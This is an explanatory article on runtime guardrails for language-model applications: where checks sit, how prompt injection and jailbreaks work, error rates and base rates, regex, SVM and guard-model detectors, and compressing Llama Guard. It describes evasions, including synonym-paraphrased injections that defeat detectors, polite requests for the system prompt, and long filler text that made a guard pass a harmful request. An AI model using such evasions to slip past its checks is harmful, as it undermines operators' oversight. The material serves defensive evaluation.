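# Runtime safety guardrails for language model applications and their robustness to adversarial prompts

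## What a runtime guardrail is and how its errors are counted

A runtime guardrail is a check that runs outside a large language model (LLM) while an application is in use. It inspects the model's input, its output or an action it is about to take, and it can intervene. An LLM generates text piece by piece in response to the text it receives. Companies have built LLMs into customer-service assistants, search tools and agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as sending an email or changing a record.

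Some guardrails are pattern rules, which are hand-written tests on the characters of a text, such as a search for words on a list. Others are guard models, which are trained classifiers or language models that judge whether a text or an action breaks a policy. A tool-call gate allows or refuses an action that the main model requests, before any software carries it out. A hosted guardrail is a provider's cloud service that receives the text and checks it, while an on-device guardrail runs on the user's phone or computer and sends no text to a server for the check.

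The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether, and how, to act on the risks in them. A guardrail under this definition both reaches a verdict about a text and decides what to do with it, and the same verdict can lead to different treatment. According to Rob Geada's September 2026 tutorial for the software company Red Hat, the verdict can come from any function that gives a yes or no about a piece of text, even one that only tests whether the text is longer than 100 characters.

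### One request, from question to reply

Suppose a customer tells the assistant on a shop's website that a parcel never came and asks for a refund. The application puts its standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the customer's message. It also searches the shop's files for the refund policy and the customer's earlier emails and adds what it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all of this as one text. It requests a refund through a payment tool, the tool returns a confirmation, and the model writes a reply.

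A developer can put a check at any of these hand-overs. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, lists five positions, of which input and output are the most common. For the refund request, the five positions are roughly as follows.

| Position | What the check receives | What it can do there |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's message | Reject it, or mask a card number and pass it on |
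| Retrieved documents | The refund policy, the e-mails | Drop a passage before the model receives it |
| Dialogue | The conversation so far | Steer to a fixed answer or a set procedure |
| Tool call | The requested refund and its amount, then the tool's result | Refuse the action, or discard the result |
| Reply | The model's draft | Edit it or hold it back |

Blocking is the bluntest response. An input check in NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* toolkit can reject a message and stop all further processing, or alter the message, for example by masking sensitive data, according to the toolkit's project page. If a customer pastes a card number into the chat, masking allows the model to help without receiving the number. Rerouting sends the request elsewhere, such as to a prewritten answer or to a model with no access to the payment tool. Escalation hands the case to a person. A check can also just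 log its verdict, with no visible effect. Operators can use the logs to find attempted attacks afterwards and respond by banning an account or repairing the weakness. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists this kind of monitoring among the defences for deployed systems.

The position of a check limits what it can catch. A check on the customer's message does not cover an e-mail that the application fetches afterwards, and a check on the reply runs too late to stop a refund that has already gone out. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* therefore has checks on actions triggered both before and after the action. Developers can also run a check by itself, without generating a model reply. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes an endpoint for this, which accepts retrieved passages and the contents of tool calls as well as user messages.

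### Guardrails, trained refusals and the first systems of 2023

A model with no guardrail around it still declines many requests because its developers trained it to, largely by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. In *NeMo Guardrails*, the NVIDIA paper that introduced the toolkit, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) call these trained-in limits embedded rails and distinguish them from programmable rails, which a developer defines and the application applies at runtime. Users cannot easily change an embedded rail, but a developer can read and edit a programmable one without retraining anything, and can use it with different models. Instructions in the system prompt belong with the model's own limits rather than with programmable rails, because only the model enforces them.

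In practice, a guardrail may be separate from the main model only in that it is a separate call with a separate task. The moderation checks in the 2023 toolkit, for example, prompted an LLM to judge first the user's message and then the draft reply. NIST warns that LLM-based detectors are also open to attack, and that their failures may correlate with those of the models they monitor.

Measurements also need to separate what the guardrail blocks from what the model itself refuses. Rebedea and colleagues tested their moderation checks on equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. With both the input and output checks on, a system built on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo blocked close to 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the helpful ones. Without the checks, the system already blocked 93% of the harmful requests, so most of the 99% is due to the model's own refusals. The checks added about six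 percentage points, which is most of the 7% that would otherwise have got through.

NVIDIA's paper on the toolkit appeared in October 2023. That December, Meta released a dedicated guard model. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a replacement for the tools that platforms used to moderate online posts. According to the paper, none of those tools distinguished between what a user asks and what an assistant answers, each enforced one fixed policy, developers could not retrain them because they could reach them only through a provider's interface, and the underlying models were small.

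Llama Guard is a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, further trained on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Its input includes the policy, written as a numbered list of categories with descriptions, so a developer can replace the policy without retraining the model. The wording of the instruction determines whether the model judges the user's prompt or the assistant's response. Its answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token (a unit of text, either a word or part of one) serves as the score.

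### Jailbreaks, injections and honest rewording

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its rules forbid. Prompt injection means putting instructions in the model's input to override what the application told it to do. The injection is direct when the user supplies the instructions, and indirect when a third party plants them in material the application will fetch, such as a web page or, in the shop's case, an e-mail. NIST points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the user.

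NIST traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that LLMs do not receive data and instructions through separate channels. The system prompt, the customer's complaint and the old e-mails all reach the model as text, with no hard boundary between instructions and material to read. SQL injection, which has affected databases for decades, is a similar flaw in which a program treats text typed into a form as a command.

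Usage of the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" has shifted. The security non-profit OWASP, which publishes a list of the main risks in LLM applications, treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing in an earlier entry, *LLM01*. The later entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, makes jailbreaking one form of prompt injection and adds that a user can cause a direct injection by accident. Blue41's introductory guide, *prompt injection 101*, instead defines jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve this goal or others, such as leaking confidential data. This last distinction is the most useful for guardrails because it explains how a check for harmful content can miss an injection completely. A sentence asking for a copy of an invoice contains nothing offensive or dangerous, but it can still be an injection if an attacker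 put it there.

Many of the unusual inputs that reach a guardrail come from ordinary users, who phrase the same question in different ways, make typing errors and write in different languages. The flip rate measures how consistent a guard is under such innocent rewording. It is the share of cases in which the guard's verdict changes although the meaning of the input has not. An adaptive attacker observes how a defence responds, changes the prompt accordingly and tries again. If a guard misses 5% of the possible rewordings of a forbidden request, a single rewording chosen at random has a 5% chance of getting through. If someone sends twenty, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, provided that the misses are independent. They probably are not, because similar versions tend to fail together, which lowers the figure, while an attacker who learns from each refusal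 can raise it. A miss rate from a fixed list of prompts is therefore a poor estimate of how the guard will perform against a person who keeps trying.

### Recall, precision and the rarity of attacks

Each verdict falls into one of four groups. When the guard flags a harmful request, that is a true positive (TP); when it lets one pass, a false negative (FN). A harmless request that the guard flags is a false positive (FP), and a harmless one that it lets pass is a true negative (TN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

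- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful cases that the check flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

"Harmful" always means harmful under some written policy. Inan and colleagues found guards hard to compare because their policies differ. Llama Guard has a category for guns and illegal weapons, while Perspective API, an older moderation tool, concentrates on toxicity. Perspective API would have low recall on a test full of weapons questions because it wasn't built to detect them.

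Many trained guards produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the developer chooses a decision threshold. If the score s runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is t, the application flags a text whenever s ≥ t. Geada's tutorial sets t at 0.5 for a small classifier that detects prompt injection. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. A recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a guard that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

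Now let the shop's assistant receive 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and give it a guard with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The guard catches 95 attacks and misses 5. Of the 99,900 harmless requests it flags 1%, which is 999. The day's flags number 1,094, and 95 of them are attacks, so precision is 95 / 1,094, or about 8.7%. More than nine flags in ten fall on ordinary customers. In general, if r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and p the share of requests that are attacks (the base rate), then

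precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

The same guard therefore looks very different depending on the mix of requests it faces:

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught per 100,000 requests | Harmless requests flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99.0% | 0.97 |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49.0% | 0.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 0.16 |

Published test sets often resemble the first row. In the data behind Llama Guard, 6,769 of the 13,997 prompts (48%) are labeled unsafe, and the test of the NeMo moderation checks used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If the rates from the NeMo test held in the shop's traffic, the system would stop about 99 attacks and 1,998 harmless requests a day, so fewer than 5% of the requests it stopped would be attacks. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate, though they can change if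 real requests differ in kind from the test set. Precision and F1 do depend on it, so an F1 score from a balanced test cannot predict precision or F1 in service.

Better recall would barely improve the shop's precision. A guard that caught all 100 attacks at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 9.1%. To reach 50% precision at the original recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%, or roughly one harmless request in 1,050. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading here because the guard scores 99.0%, while a guard that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

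The effect of the 999 false alarms depends on what the application does with each flag. If it only logs the flags, the false alarms do almost no harm. If a staff member spends one minute on each flag, the 1,094 flags take more than 18 hours of work a day. If the application blocks every flagged request, 999 customers get no answer.

### Deterministic, rule-based and correct

A deterministic check always returns the same verdict for the same input and the same version of the check. Writers often use the word differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), for example, describes its safety layers as deterministic because configuration and code determine their behaviour, rather than a model's judgment. That describes a rule-based check, which can be non-deterministic. Geada imagines a rule that applies only on a Wednesday in October, so the same text could pass on Tuesday and fail the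 next day.

A trained classifier can also be deterministic. Its weights are fixed after training, so the same arithmetic on the same text gives the same score. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small classifiers for tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. Repeating a run in an identical setting gave bit-for-bit identical scores on every hardware and software configuration they tried.

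An identical setting is hard to achieve. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. That order depends partly on how many requests the serving software processes together in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a model may therefore write different text for the same prompt when it is processed alone and when it is processed in a batch. This happens even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token.

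Kasa and colleagues measured how such changes affect classifiers. Less precise arithmetic changed no labels for their standard BERT classifiers and about 1% of labels for one design based on GPT-2. Padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length, changed the label in about one in five comparisons for the GPT-2 designs and in none for BERT. In the affected models, padding shifted the position number of every real token, so the classifier effectively received a different input. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect. Under the less precise arithmetic, changing only the shape of the batch shifted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points. Even settings that changed almost no labels shifted probabilities by tens of points. Such shifts can change the decisions of a guard with a strict threshold, because a score can cross 0.9 while the more probable label stays the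 same. None of these classifiers was a guard model, so the effects may differ in size for guards.

Customers of a hosted model do not control how their requests are batched. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), says that hosted models give different outputs for the same input mainly because batch size varies with server load. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that the verdicts of hosted LLM judges vary between runs even at temperature zero with the model version fixed. It lists batch effects among the plausible causes but could not isolate them from outside the service. Running a model locally can reduce this variation but does not always eliminate it. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical agents, run-to-run variation at temperature zero fell to zero for three of four local models. The fourth scored 0.027 on the study's measure of variation,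 slightly more than a hosted model's 0.023. Engineers have since built numerical routines whose results do not depend on the batch, though they run somewhat slower.

A deterministic check gives the same verdict each time it sees the same prompt, even if the verdict is wrong. Geada's longer list of pattern rules, for example, blocked a laptop owner who asked how to enter recovery mode and a webcam user who wanted to turn off a filter. An operator can reproduce a disputed verdict and trace it to a particular rule, but an attacker can also reuse a prompt that has passed once until somebody changes the check.

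## Pattern rules and other fixed checks on text

A typical rule-based check cleans up the text, searches it for words and patterns, validates anything that looks like structured data, combines the matches into a verdict and logs the rule responsible for it.

### From raw text to a logged verdict

When a customer of the shop writes, "You charged my card 4000 1234 5678 9017 twice," the check first normalises the message. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate codes for ordinary Latin letters and the wide versions used in East Asian typesetting, as well as characters with no width. Normalisation converts variants to one form, removes invisible characters and collapses repeated spaces, so one rule covers them all. Parapet's *Stop prompt injection before it reaches your LLM*, the website of an open-source firewall that sits between an application and its model,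 describes scanning for known phrases after this step. The standard forms still keep the Cyrillic "а" distinct from the Latin "a", so catching look-alikes requires a separate table. Lower-casing the text also removes information that some rules need.

The check then searches the text with word lists and regular expressions. A regular expression, or regex, is a compact description of a set of strings. One regex in Parapet's sample policy, `sk-[a-zA-Z0-9]{20,}`, matches "sk-" followed by at least 20 letters or digits, the form of some secret keys that programs use to log in to a service. A regex for four groups of four digits would find the card number.

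Word lists are easy to get wrong. *The Substring Trap*, a self-published analysis of 207,391 posts and comments by AI agents on social networks, searched for 56 phrases typical of prompt injection. The first scanner flagged 9.87% of the items. Its keyword "DAN", the name of a well-known jailbreak, matched 7,706 times, almost always inside words such as "redundant" and "dance". A corrected scanner, which matched only whole words and required capitals for some keywords, flagged 1.48%. That figure is still an upper bound on the share of attacks, because the scanner also flags posts that only quote an injection.

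A check on structured data can test more than its format. Card issuers choose the last digit of a card number so that the whole number passes the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the check doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds the results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. In the customer's made-up number, the digits to double are 4, 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 1. They become 8, 0, 2, 6, 1, 5, 9 and 2, which add up to 33. The remaining digits, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 0 and 7, add up to 27. The total is 60, so the number passes.

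For any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit passes the checksum. If the digits of 16-digit order or tracking numbers are effectively random, the checksum therefore rules out about nine in ten of them, while every correctly typed card number still passes. A card number with one mistyped digit fails and goes unmasked, though a developer may prefer to mask it too.

Next, the check turns its hits into a verdict. The simplest policy is to act on any hit. Alternatively, each category of rule can carry a weight, and the application blocks when the total reaches a threshold. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, sets out such a scheme for whole conversations in Parapet. A message that tries to change the model's role scores 0.5, for example, and one that claims someone has already given permission scores 0.3. A message's score is the sum for the categories it matches, up to 1. The conversation's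 score is then

score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + 0.15 × number of categories beyond the first,

plus bonuses for steadily rising scores and for near-identical repeats. Parapet blocks at 0.7. If two of four messages match, one scoring 0.3 and the other 0.5 in different categories, the total is 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.15 = 0.875. Averaging would fail here: a user whose every message scores 0.5 has an average of 0.5 however long they continue.

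With this formula, Parapet caught 534 of 588 attack conversations (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless ones (1.2%). However, Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences in the categories that the rules cover, so the recall mostly measures how well the scoring works. On two other collections, in which the attackers used innocuous language throughout, recall was zero. Small changes to the formula can also shift recall sharply. In trials of other values for the 0.45 factor, an increase from 0.375 to 0.4 raised recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because conversations in which every message matched a single 0.3 category then reached exactly 0.7.

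Finally, the check writes its log entry. For the card message, the entry might record that version 3 of the card-number rule matched characters 21 to 39, the checksum passed and the application masked the number. It should omit the number itself, because card details could also leak from the log.

### Why a reworded question gets through

Jared Lewis, who develops an on-device checker called Newton, gives the example of a rule against medical advice that blocks "What medication should I take?" His site does not explain how Newton recognises the question, but a developer could write the rule as a regex:

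`what (medication|medicine|drug) should i take`

This rule covers three wordings. It misses other requests for the same advice, such as "Which tablets would help my headache?" and "My head has been pounding since noon, and there's ibuprofen in the cupboard", which isn't phrased as a question. It also blocks "What medication should I take out of my hand luggage?", which is about airport security.

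Adding synonyms to a regex is easy, and one with five positions and six alternatives at each covers 6^5 = 7,776 wordings. But these wordings all share one sentence structure, and people can restructure a sentence in ways that no list of synonyms anticipates. Broader rules can block harmless questions. For example, a rule that blocks every mention of ibuprofen would also stop a customer from asking whether the shop sells it. A program can always determine whether a text contains a listed phrase, but that doesn't establish whether the text asks for medical advice.

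How much this matters depends on how attackers phrase their requests. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran only the regex rules of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on several public collections of attacks.

| Collection | Attacks flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| deepset, mostly paraphrased injections | 1 of 60 | 1.7% |
| Garak, two families of injection probes | 3,294 of 5,968 | 55.2% |
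| Open-Prompt-Injection, attacks built from templates | 128 of 200 | 64.0% |
| InjecAgent, instructions planted in tool results | 1,796 of 2,108 | 85.2% |
| LLMail-Inject, challenge submissions | 978 of 1,000 | 97.8% |

The same rules caught from under 2% to nearly 98% of attacks, depending on the collection. The LLMail-Inject sample consists largely of direct commands to override earlier instructions, which the rules target explicitly. Across the middle three collections, average recall was about 92% for explicit overrides and 99% for attempts to extract data, which often contain a web address or an account identifier, but only about 37% for subtle indirect injections that read like ordinary requests.

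False alarms varied almost as widely. The rules flagged 3 of 339 harmless prompts in NotInject, a set of prompts containing words that also occur in attacks. In AgentHarm, a set of tasks for agents, they flagged 56 of 176 harmless tasks, or 31.8%. Munirathinam attributes the AgentHarm false alarms to legitimate requests that combine action verbs with administrative terms.

### Seventy-five rules and a small trained classifier

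In March 2026, Parapet's developer reported that the firewall's 75 hand-written patterns, which cover ten categories of attack, had a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 14.1%. The developer also reported that a small trained classifier caught about 96% of attacks on a test set of 248 attacks and 276 harmless cases.

The regex figures cannot come from that test set. A recall of 14.1% on 248 attacks means 35 were caught. Precision would then be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one, so it could not be 99.2%. Both percentages are possible only if the set contains at least 827 attacks. Unless one of the figures is a mistake, they most likely come from an earlier, larger test, and the project had previously used one with 2,386 cases. The gap between 14% and 96% therefore doesn't compare the two methods on the same cases. The deepset result makes it plausible that the patterns missed most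 attacks, but the size of the classifier's advantage remains uncertain.

The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), and it too works on characters. It breaks a text into overlapping pieces of three to five characters, taken within words. "Ignore", for example, yields "ign", "gno", "nor" and "ore", as well as longer pieces and pieces that mark the edges of the word. Training assigns a weight to each of up to 15,000 pieces, positive if the piece points towards an attack and negative if it points away. The score of a text x is

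s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where xⱼ measures the presence of piece j, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. The classifier flags the text when the score is above zero. Suppose "ign", "gno" and "nor" have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, each counts as 1 when present, and b is −0.8. A text containing "ignoring" then scores 0.4 from these pieces and the constant, even if that form of the word never appeared in training. If other pieces contribute −0.6, the total falls to −0.2 and the text passes. A regex gives no such partial credit.

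To find the weights, the standard form of the method minimises

½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ s(xᵢ)),

where yᵢ is +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless text. The first term favours small weights, which gives a wide gap between the two groups. The second adds a penalty for each training text on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets the balance between the two terms. The finished check is a single sum, as deterministic as a regex. It took a median of 0.13 milliseconds.

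The developer was mainly concerned with the choice of training data. The Mirror method pairs attacks with comparable harmless texts so that the classifier's weights don't simply reflect a topic or a language. The 5,000 training texts covered 31 of the 32 combinations of eight attack types and four languages (English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic). On the 524-case test, the classifier caught 238 of 248 attacks. Prompt Guard 2, a 22-million-parameter guard model from Meta, caught 110 at its default settings and took a median of 49 milliseconds.

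But the SVM also flagged 31 of the 276 harmless texts (11.2%), while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14. At that rate, the shop with 99,900 harmless requests a day would get about 11,200 false alarms. The test cases also covered the same kinds of attack and the same languages as the training data, which favours the SVM. It wrongly flagged 51.9% of documents about security, many of which quote attacks to discuss them. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 cut this to 12.3%, but may have lowered recall. The SVM matches text more loosely than a regex does, but it still cannot reliably distinguish an instruction from a quotation of one.

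### Paraphrased injections in business documents

One of the two fixed detectors that Prompt-shield adds to its regexes borrows a method biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It lines up a text with 187 stored attack phrases and gives 3 points for an identical word, 2 for a listed synonym and −1 for a mismatch or a gap. A four-word phrase made entirely of listed synonyms scores 8, against 12 for the original, so a paraphrase can still score close to the original. On the deepset collection, this detector raised the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14 of 60, but it also raised false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13 of 339. When Munirathinam reworded 20 attacks with synonyms missing from the detector's table, the number caught fell from 19 to none.

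The other detector checks for signs of a second author. It measures features such as sentence length, capital letters and common function words in overlapping 50-token stretches and flags a document when neighbouring stretches differ sharply. In an earlier test on 80 synthetic documents, adding it to the regexes produced an F1 score of 1.000. The planted instructions in that test were conspicuous, often in capitals, and Munirathinam had designed the test knowing what the detector measured.

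The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects the impression this left. It reports a new test on 50 business documents, generated from templates, in which 30 contained an injection in the same calm tone as the surrounding text. The full engine, with its trained classifier switched off, caught 22 of the 30 (73.3%) and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents (10%). There were six injections in each of five families:

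| Attack family | Caught |
|---|---|
| Extracting data | 6 of 6 |
| Changing the model's role | 6 of 6 |
| Misusing tools | 6 of 6 |
| Overriding instructions | 3 of 6 |
| Revealing the system prompt | 1 of 6 |

The two weakest families are those whose wording most resembles a legitimate request, such as a polite note asking for the system prompt so an auditor can check it.

On its own, the style detector caught no attacks in the new test. Munirathinam presents this as a fall in F1 score from 1.000 to 0.000, but the earlier score was for the detector and the regexes combined, and the regexes alone had scored 0.889. The style detector also flagged two clean documents, as many as the full engine did. Removing it would apparently have eliminated both false alarms without missing any more attacks.

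These figures come from small samples, so the 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method) are wide, running from about 56% to 86% for recall and from 3% to 30% for the false-positive rate. The documents, injections and detectors all came from the same project, although according to the paper the documents were not designed around the detectors' settings.

### What "zero false positives" can mean

Newton's developer makes a much stronger claim in *Deterministic AI Safety Governor for iOS*, a post on Apple's developer forum. The post reports a 96% catch rate across 847 test cases, with no false positives on harmless prompts, but doesn't describe the test set or give the number of harmless prompts. According to the post, Newton runs entirely on the device, returns the same result for the same input and logs every validation. A second post, *Pre-inference AI Safety Governor for FoundationModels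 (Swift, On-Device)*, reports that version 1.3 caught 33 of 35 adversarial prompts. That is an average of two or three prompts for each of the 14 detection categories, and the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 81% to 98%.

Newton's policy further complicates the claim. Its categories include "Decide for me" requests and requests to cite a particular report by the US Centers for Disease Control. Newton treats the citation request as a risk because the model might invent the report's contents. If the test labels such a request as adversarial, blocking it counts as a success, although many users would call it a false alarm.

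Even with labels that everyone accepts, a count of zero leaves room for errors. Suppose the true false-positive rate is f and a tester tries n independent harmless prompts. The chance of seeing no false alarm is (1 − f)^n. The largest f that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies

(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After no errors in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

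Even if Newton's test had included 400 harmless prompts with no false alarms, the true false-positive rate could still be 0.75%, or about 750 false alarms a day in the shop. The shop needed a rate of about 0.095% for half of its flags to be real attacks, and supporting that figure would take about 3,160 harmless prompts without a false alarm. Those prompts would also have to resemble the shop's real traffic, because a check that passes thousands of easy weather questions might still flag a customer who is angry about a refund. Prompt-shield's regexes flagged none of 56 harmless prompts in the deepset result, but their true false-positive rate could still be about 5%.

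### Where fixed rules fit

Rules suit things that have a fixed form, such as secret keys, card numbers, and limits on length and file type. They also suit canary tokens, which are unique strings that Parapet can place in the system prompt. If the string appears in a reply, the system prompt is leaking, and an exact search will find it as long as the string is unchanged. Parapet's sample pattern for secret keys beginning with "sk-" likewise cannot match a key once encoding has changed those characters, although Parapet's site claims that its regexes catch keys the model has tried to encode or obfuscate.

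Rules also help when an attack is already known. An operator who finds an attack string in the logs can block it within minutes, without retraining anything, and can test the new rule against past traffic before switching it on. In the prompt-shield tests, the regexes caught most explicit overrides, so they can remove crude attempts with little computation before a slower check runs. A message that passes has only avoided the listed patterns, so the application still needs another way to judge a request for medical advice that contains none of the expected words.

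## Guard models and how they are made small enough for a device

A guard model can recognise a request for medical advice that contains none of the words on a keyword list, because it was trained on many phrasings of such requests. But it needs far more memory and computation than a regex. The guards in this section range from 15 million to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and only the smaller ones fit on a phone.

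### From text to score

Most guard models follow one of two designs. A generative guard is an LLM whose first word is the verdict, as in the original Llama Guard. Before an LLM produces a word, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A guard needs only two of these logits. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, which describes an open-source guardrail platform, turn them into a probability:

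p(unsafe) = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁),

where z₁ is the logit of "unsafe" and z₀ that of "safe". The platform flags the text if this probability reaches the threshold τ. Suppose the logits are 3.1 for "unsafe" and 2.3 for "safe". Only the difference of 0.8 matters, and it gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. The platform would flag the text at τ = 0.5 and pass it at τ = 0.7. Wang and Li label thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 "low", "medium" and "high". An administrator who wants high sensitivity therefore needs the low threshold.

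A guard that stops after one word needs a single pass through the model. Each further token, for a category or an explanation, takes another pass.

The layout of the prompt also affects security. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a generative guard with 0.6 billion parameters for Russian and English. Its prompt starts with the policy and ends with the message to judge, so an application that shortens long inputs removes the message if it cuts the end and the policy if it cuts the start. In one trial, the guard labelled a harmful request as safe when the request was accompanied by about 80,000 tokens of filler, roughly twice the length the team had verified. An application should therefore cap the length and make any cuts in the middle.

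The other design, the encoder classifier, writes no text. An encoder turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words, and combines these into one vector h for the whole text. A final layer computes

score = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in Parapet's SVM. In the SVM, however, "ignore" contributes the same amount in "ignore my last e-mail, the parcel came" as in an attack, while an encoder can represent the two uses differently.

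Oblakov and colleagues compared their generative guard with a classification layer they trained on the same data. On 10,934 Russian requests, the generative guard had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe texts) of 0.898, against 0.822 for the classification layer. This is one comparison at one model size, so it doesn't show that generative guards are better in general.

Neither design works well at this size without special training. The 0.6-billion-parameter base model, prompted to act as a guard without that training, missed 87% of the harmful requests in an English test set. The trained guard missed 20.6%, though it also used a different prompt.

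### Policies that change from one request to the next

Developers using the original Llama Guard could replace the list of categories in the prompt. OpenGuardrails lets them choose the categories and set the threshold for each request. For example, a bank could check for data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site using the same model could turn off the political category.

Other guards accept a policy written in the operator's own words. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) as a pair of open-weight reasoning models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that classify content under a supplied policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested the smaller model with the policy in the developer message and the prompt and response to be judged in the user message. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark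 for guards of this kind, uses the same arrangement. It also tests DynaGuard-8B, which receives a numbered list of rules and a transcript and answers "PASS" or "FAIL", with an explanation if the prompt requests one.

A long rulebook slows every check, so some newer guards first select the part that applies. *RePolicy* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter guard for agents that fetches policies from a library of 30, containing 358 clauses. The paper warns that the guard's decisions depend on how complete and correct those policies are, and advises against using it as the only control where the stakes are high. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in a tree that operators can edit. Its model finds the relevant branch and then judges the text under that branch's policies. On 7,033 cases, it gave the right safety verdict 93.7% of the time, with a mean latency of 58 milliseconds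 and a routing accuracy of 93.1%. Routing adds a source of error, because a guard can select the wrong policy even if it then applies that policy correctly.

Even at four bits per parameter, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model would need about 10 GB for its weights, more than most phones can spare for a single safety check.

### How Meta compressed Llama Guard

Engineers shrink models mainly by pruning, which removes parts of the network, and quantisation, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. They often add distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) combined all three in *LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* to fit a guard model onto an Android phone. The model is two years old, but they report its size after each step.

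| Step | What it removes | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Llama 3.2 1B | Nothing | 2.8 GB |
| Pruning | 4 of 16 layers, and about a fifth of the units inside the rest | 2.1 GB |
| Quantising the main layers | 12 of the 16 bits in each weight | 0.9 GB |
| Quantising the input vocabulary | 12 of the 16 bits in each weight | 0.5 GB |
| Trimming the output vocabulary | All but 20 of about 128,000 possible output tokens | 0.4 GB |

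To choose which layers to prune, the team measured the cosine similarity between the vector entering each layer and the vector leaving it:

similarity = (x_in · x_out) / (‖x_in‖ × ‖x_out‖).

A value near 1 means the layer barely changes the vector's direction, so the model can probably do without it. (The paper's text recommends cutting layers with low similarity, which seems to be a mistake.) In the remaining layers, the team measured the average squared activation of each unit and cut the number of units from 8,192 to 6,400.

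The quantised weights can take only 16 values, the whole numbers from −8 to 7. For each group of 256 weights, the software stores one scale, equal to the largest absolute weight divided by 7.5. If the largest absolute weight in a group is 0.15, the scale is 0.02. A weight of 0.047 then becomes 0.047 / 0.02 = 2.35, which rounds to 2, and the model uses 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. To limit the effect of these rounding errors, the team also applied the rounding during training so that the weights could adapt to it. For the input vocabulary, rounding after training was enough.

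The last reduction, trimming the output layer, works only for a guard model because a general-purpose LLM needs its whole vocabulary to write. Llama Guard uses only 20 tokens: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers of 14 harm categories and four formatting tokens. Keeping only these in the output layer reduced it from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000 and saved 131 MB.

Distillation saves no space. Its purpose here was to recover accuracy lost in the other steps. The team trained the small model to match the probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, by minimising

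−Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token).

If the teacher gives a borderline message a 70% probability of being unsafe, the student is trained to output 70% rather than 100%. Training the student this way raised F1 by 1.3 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning.

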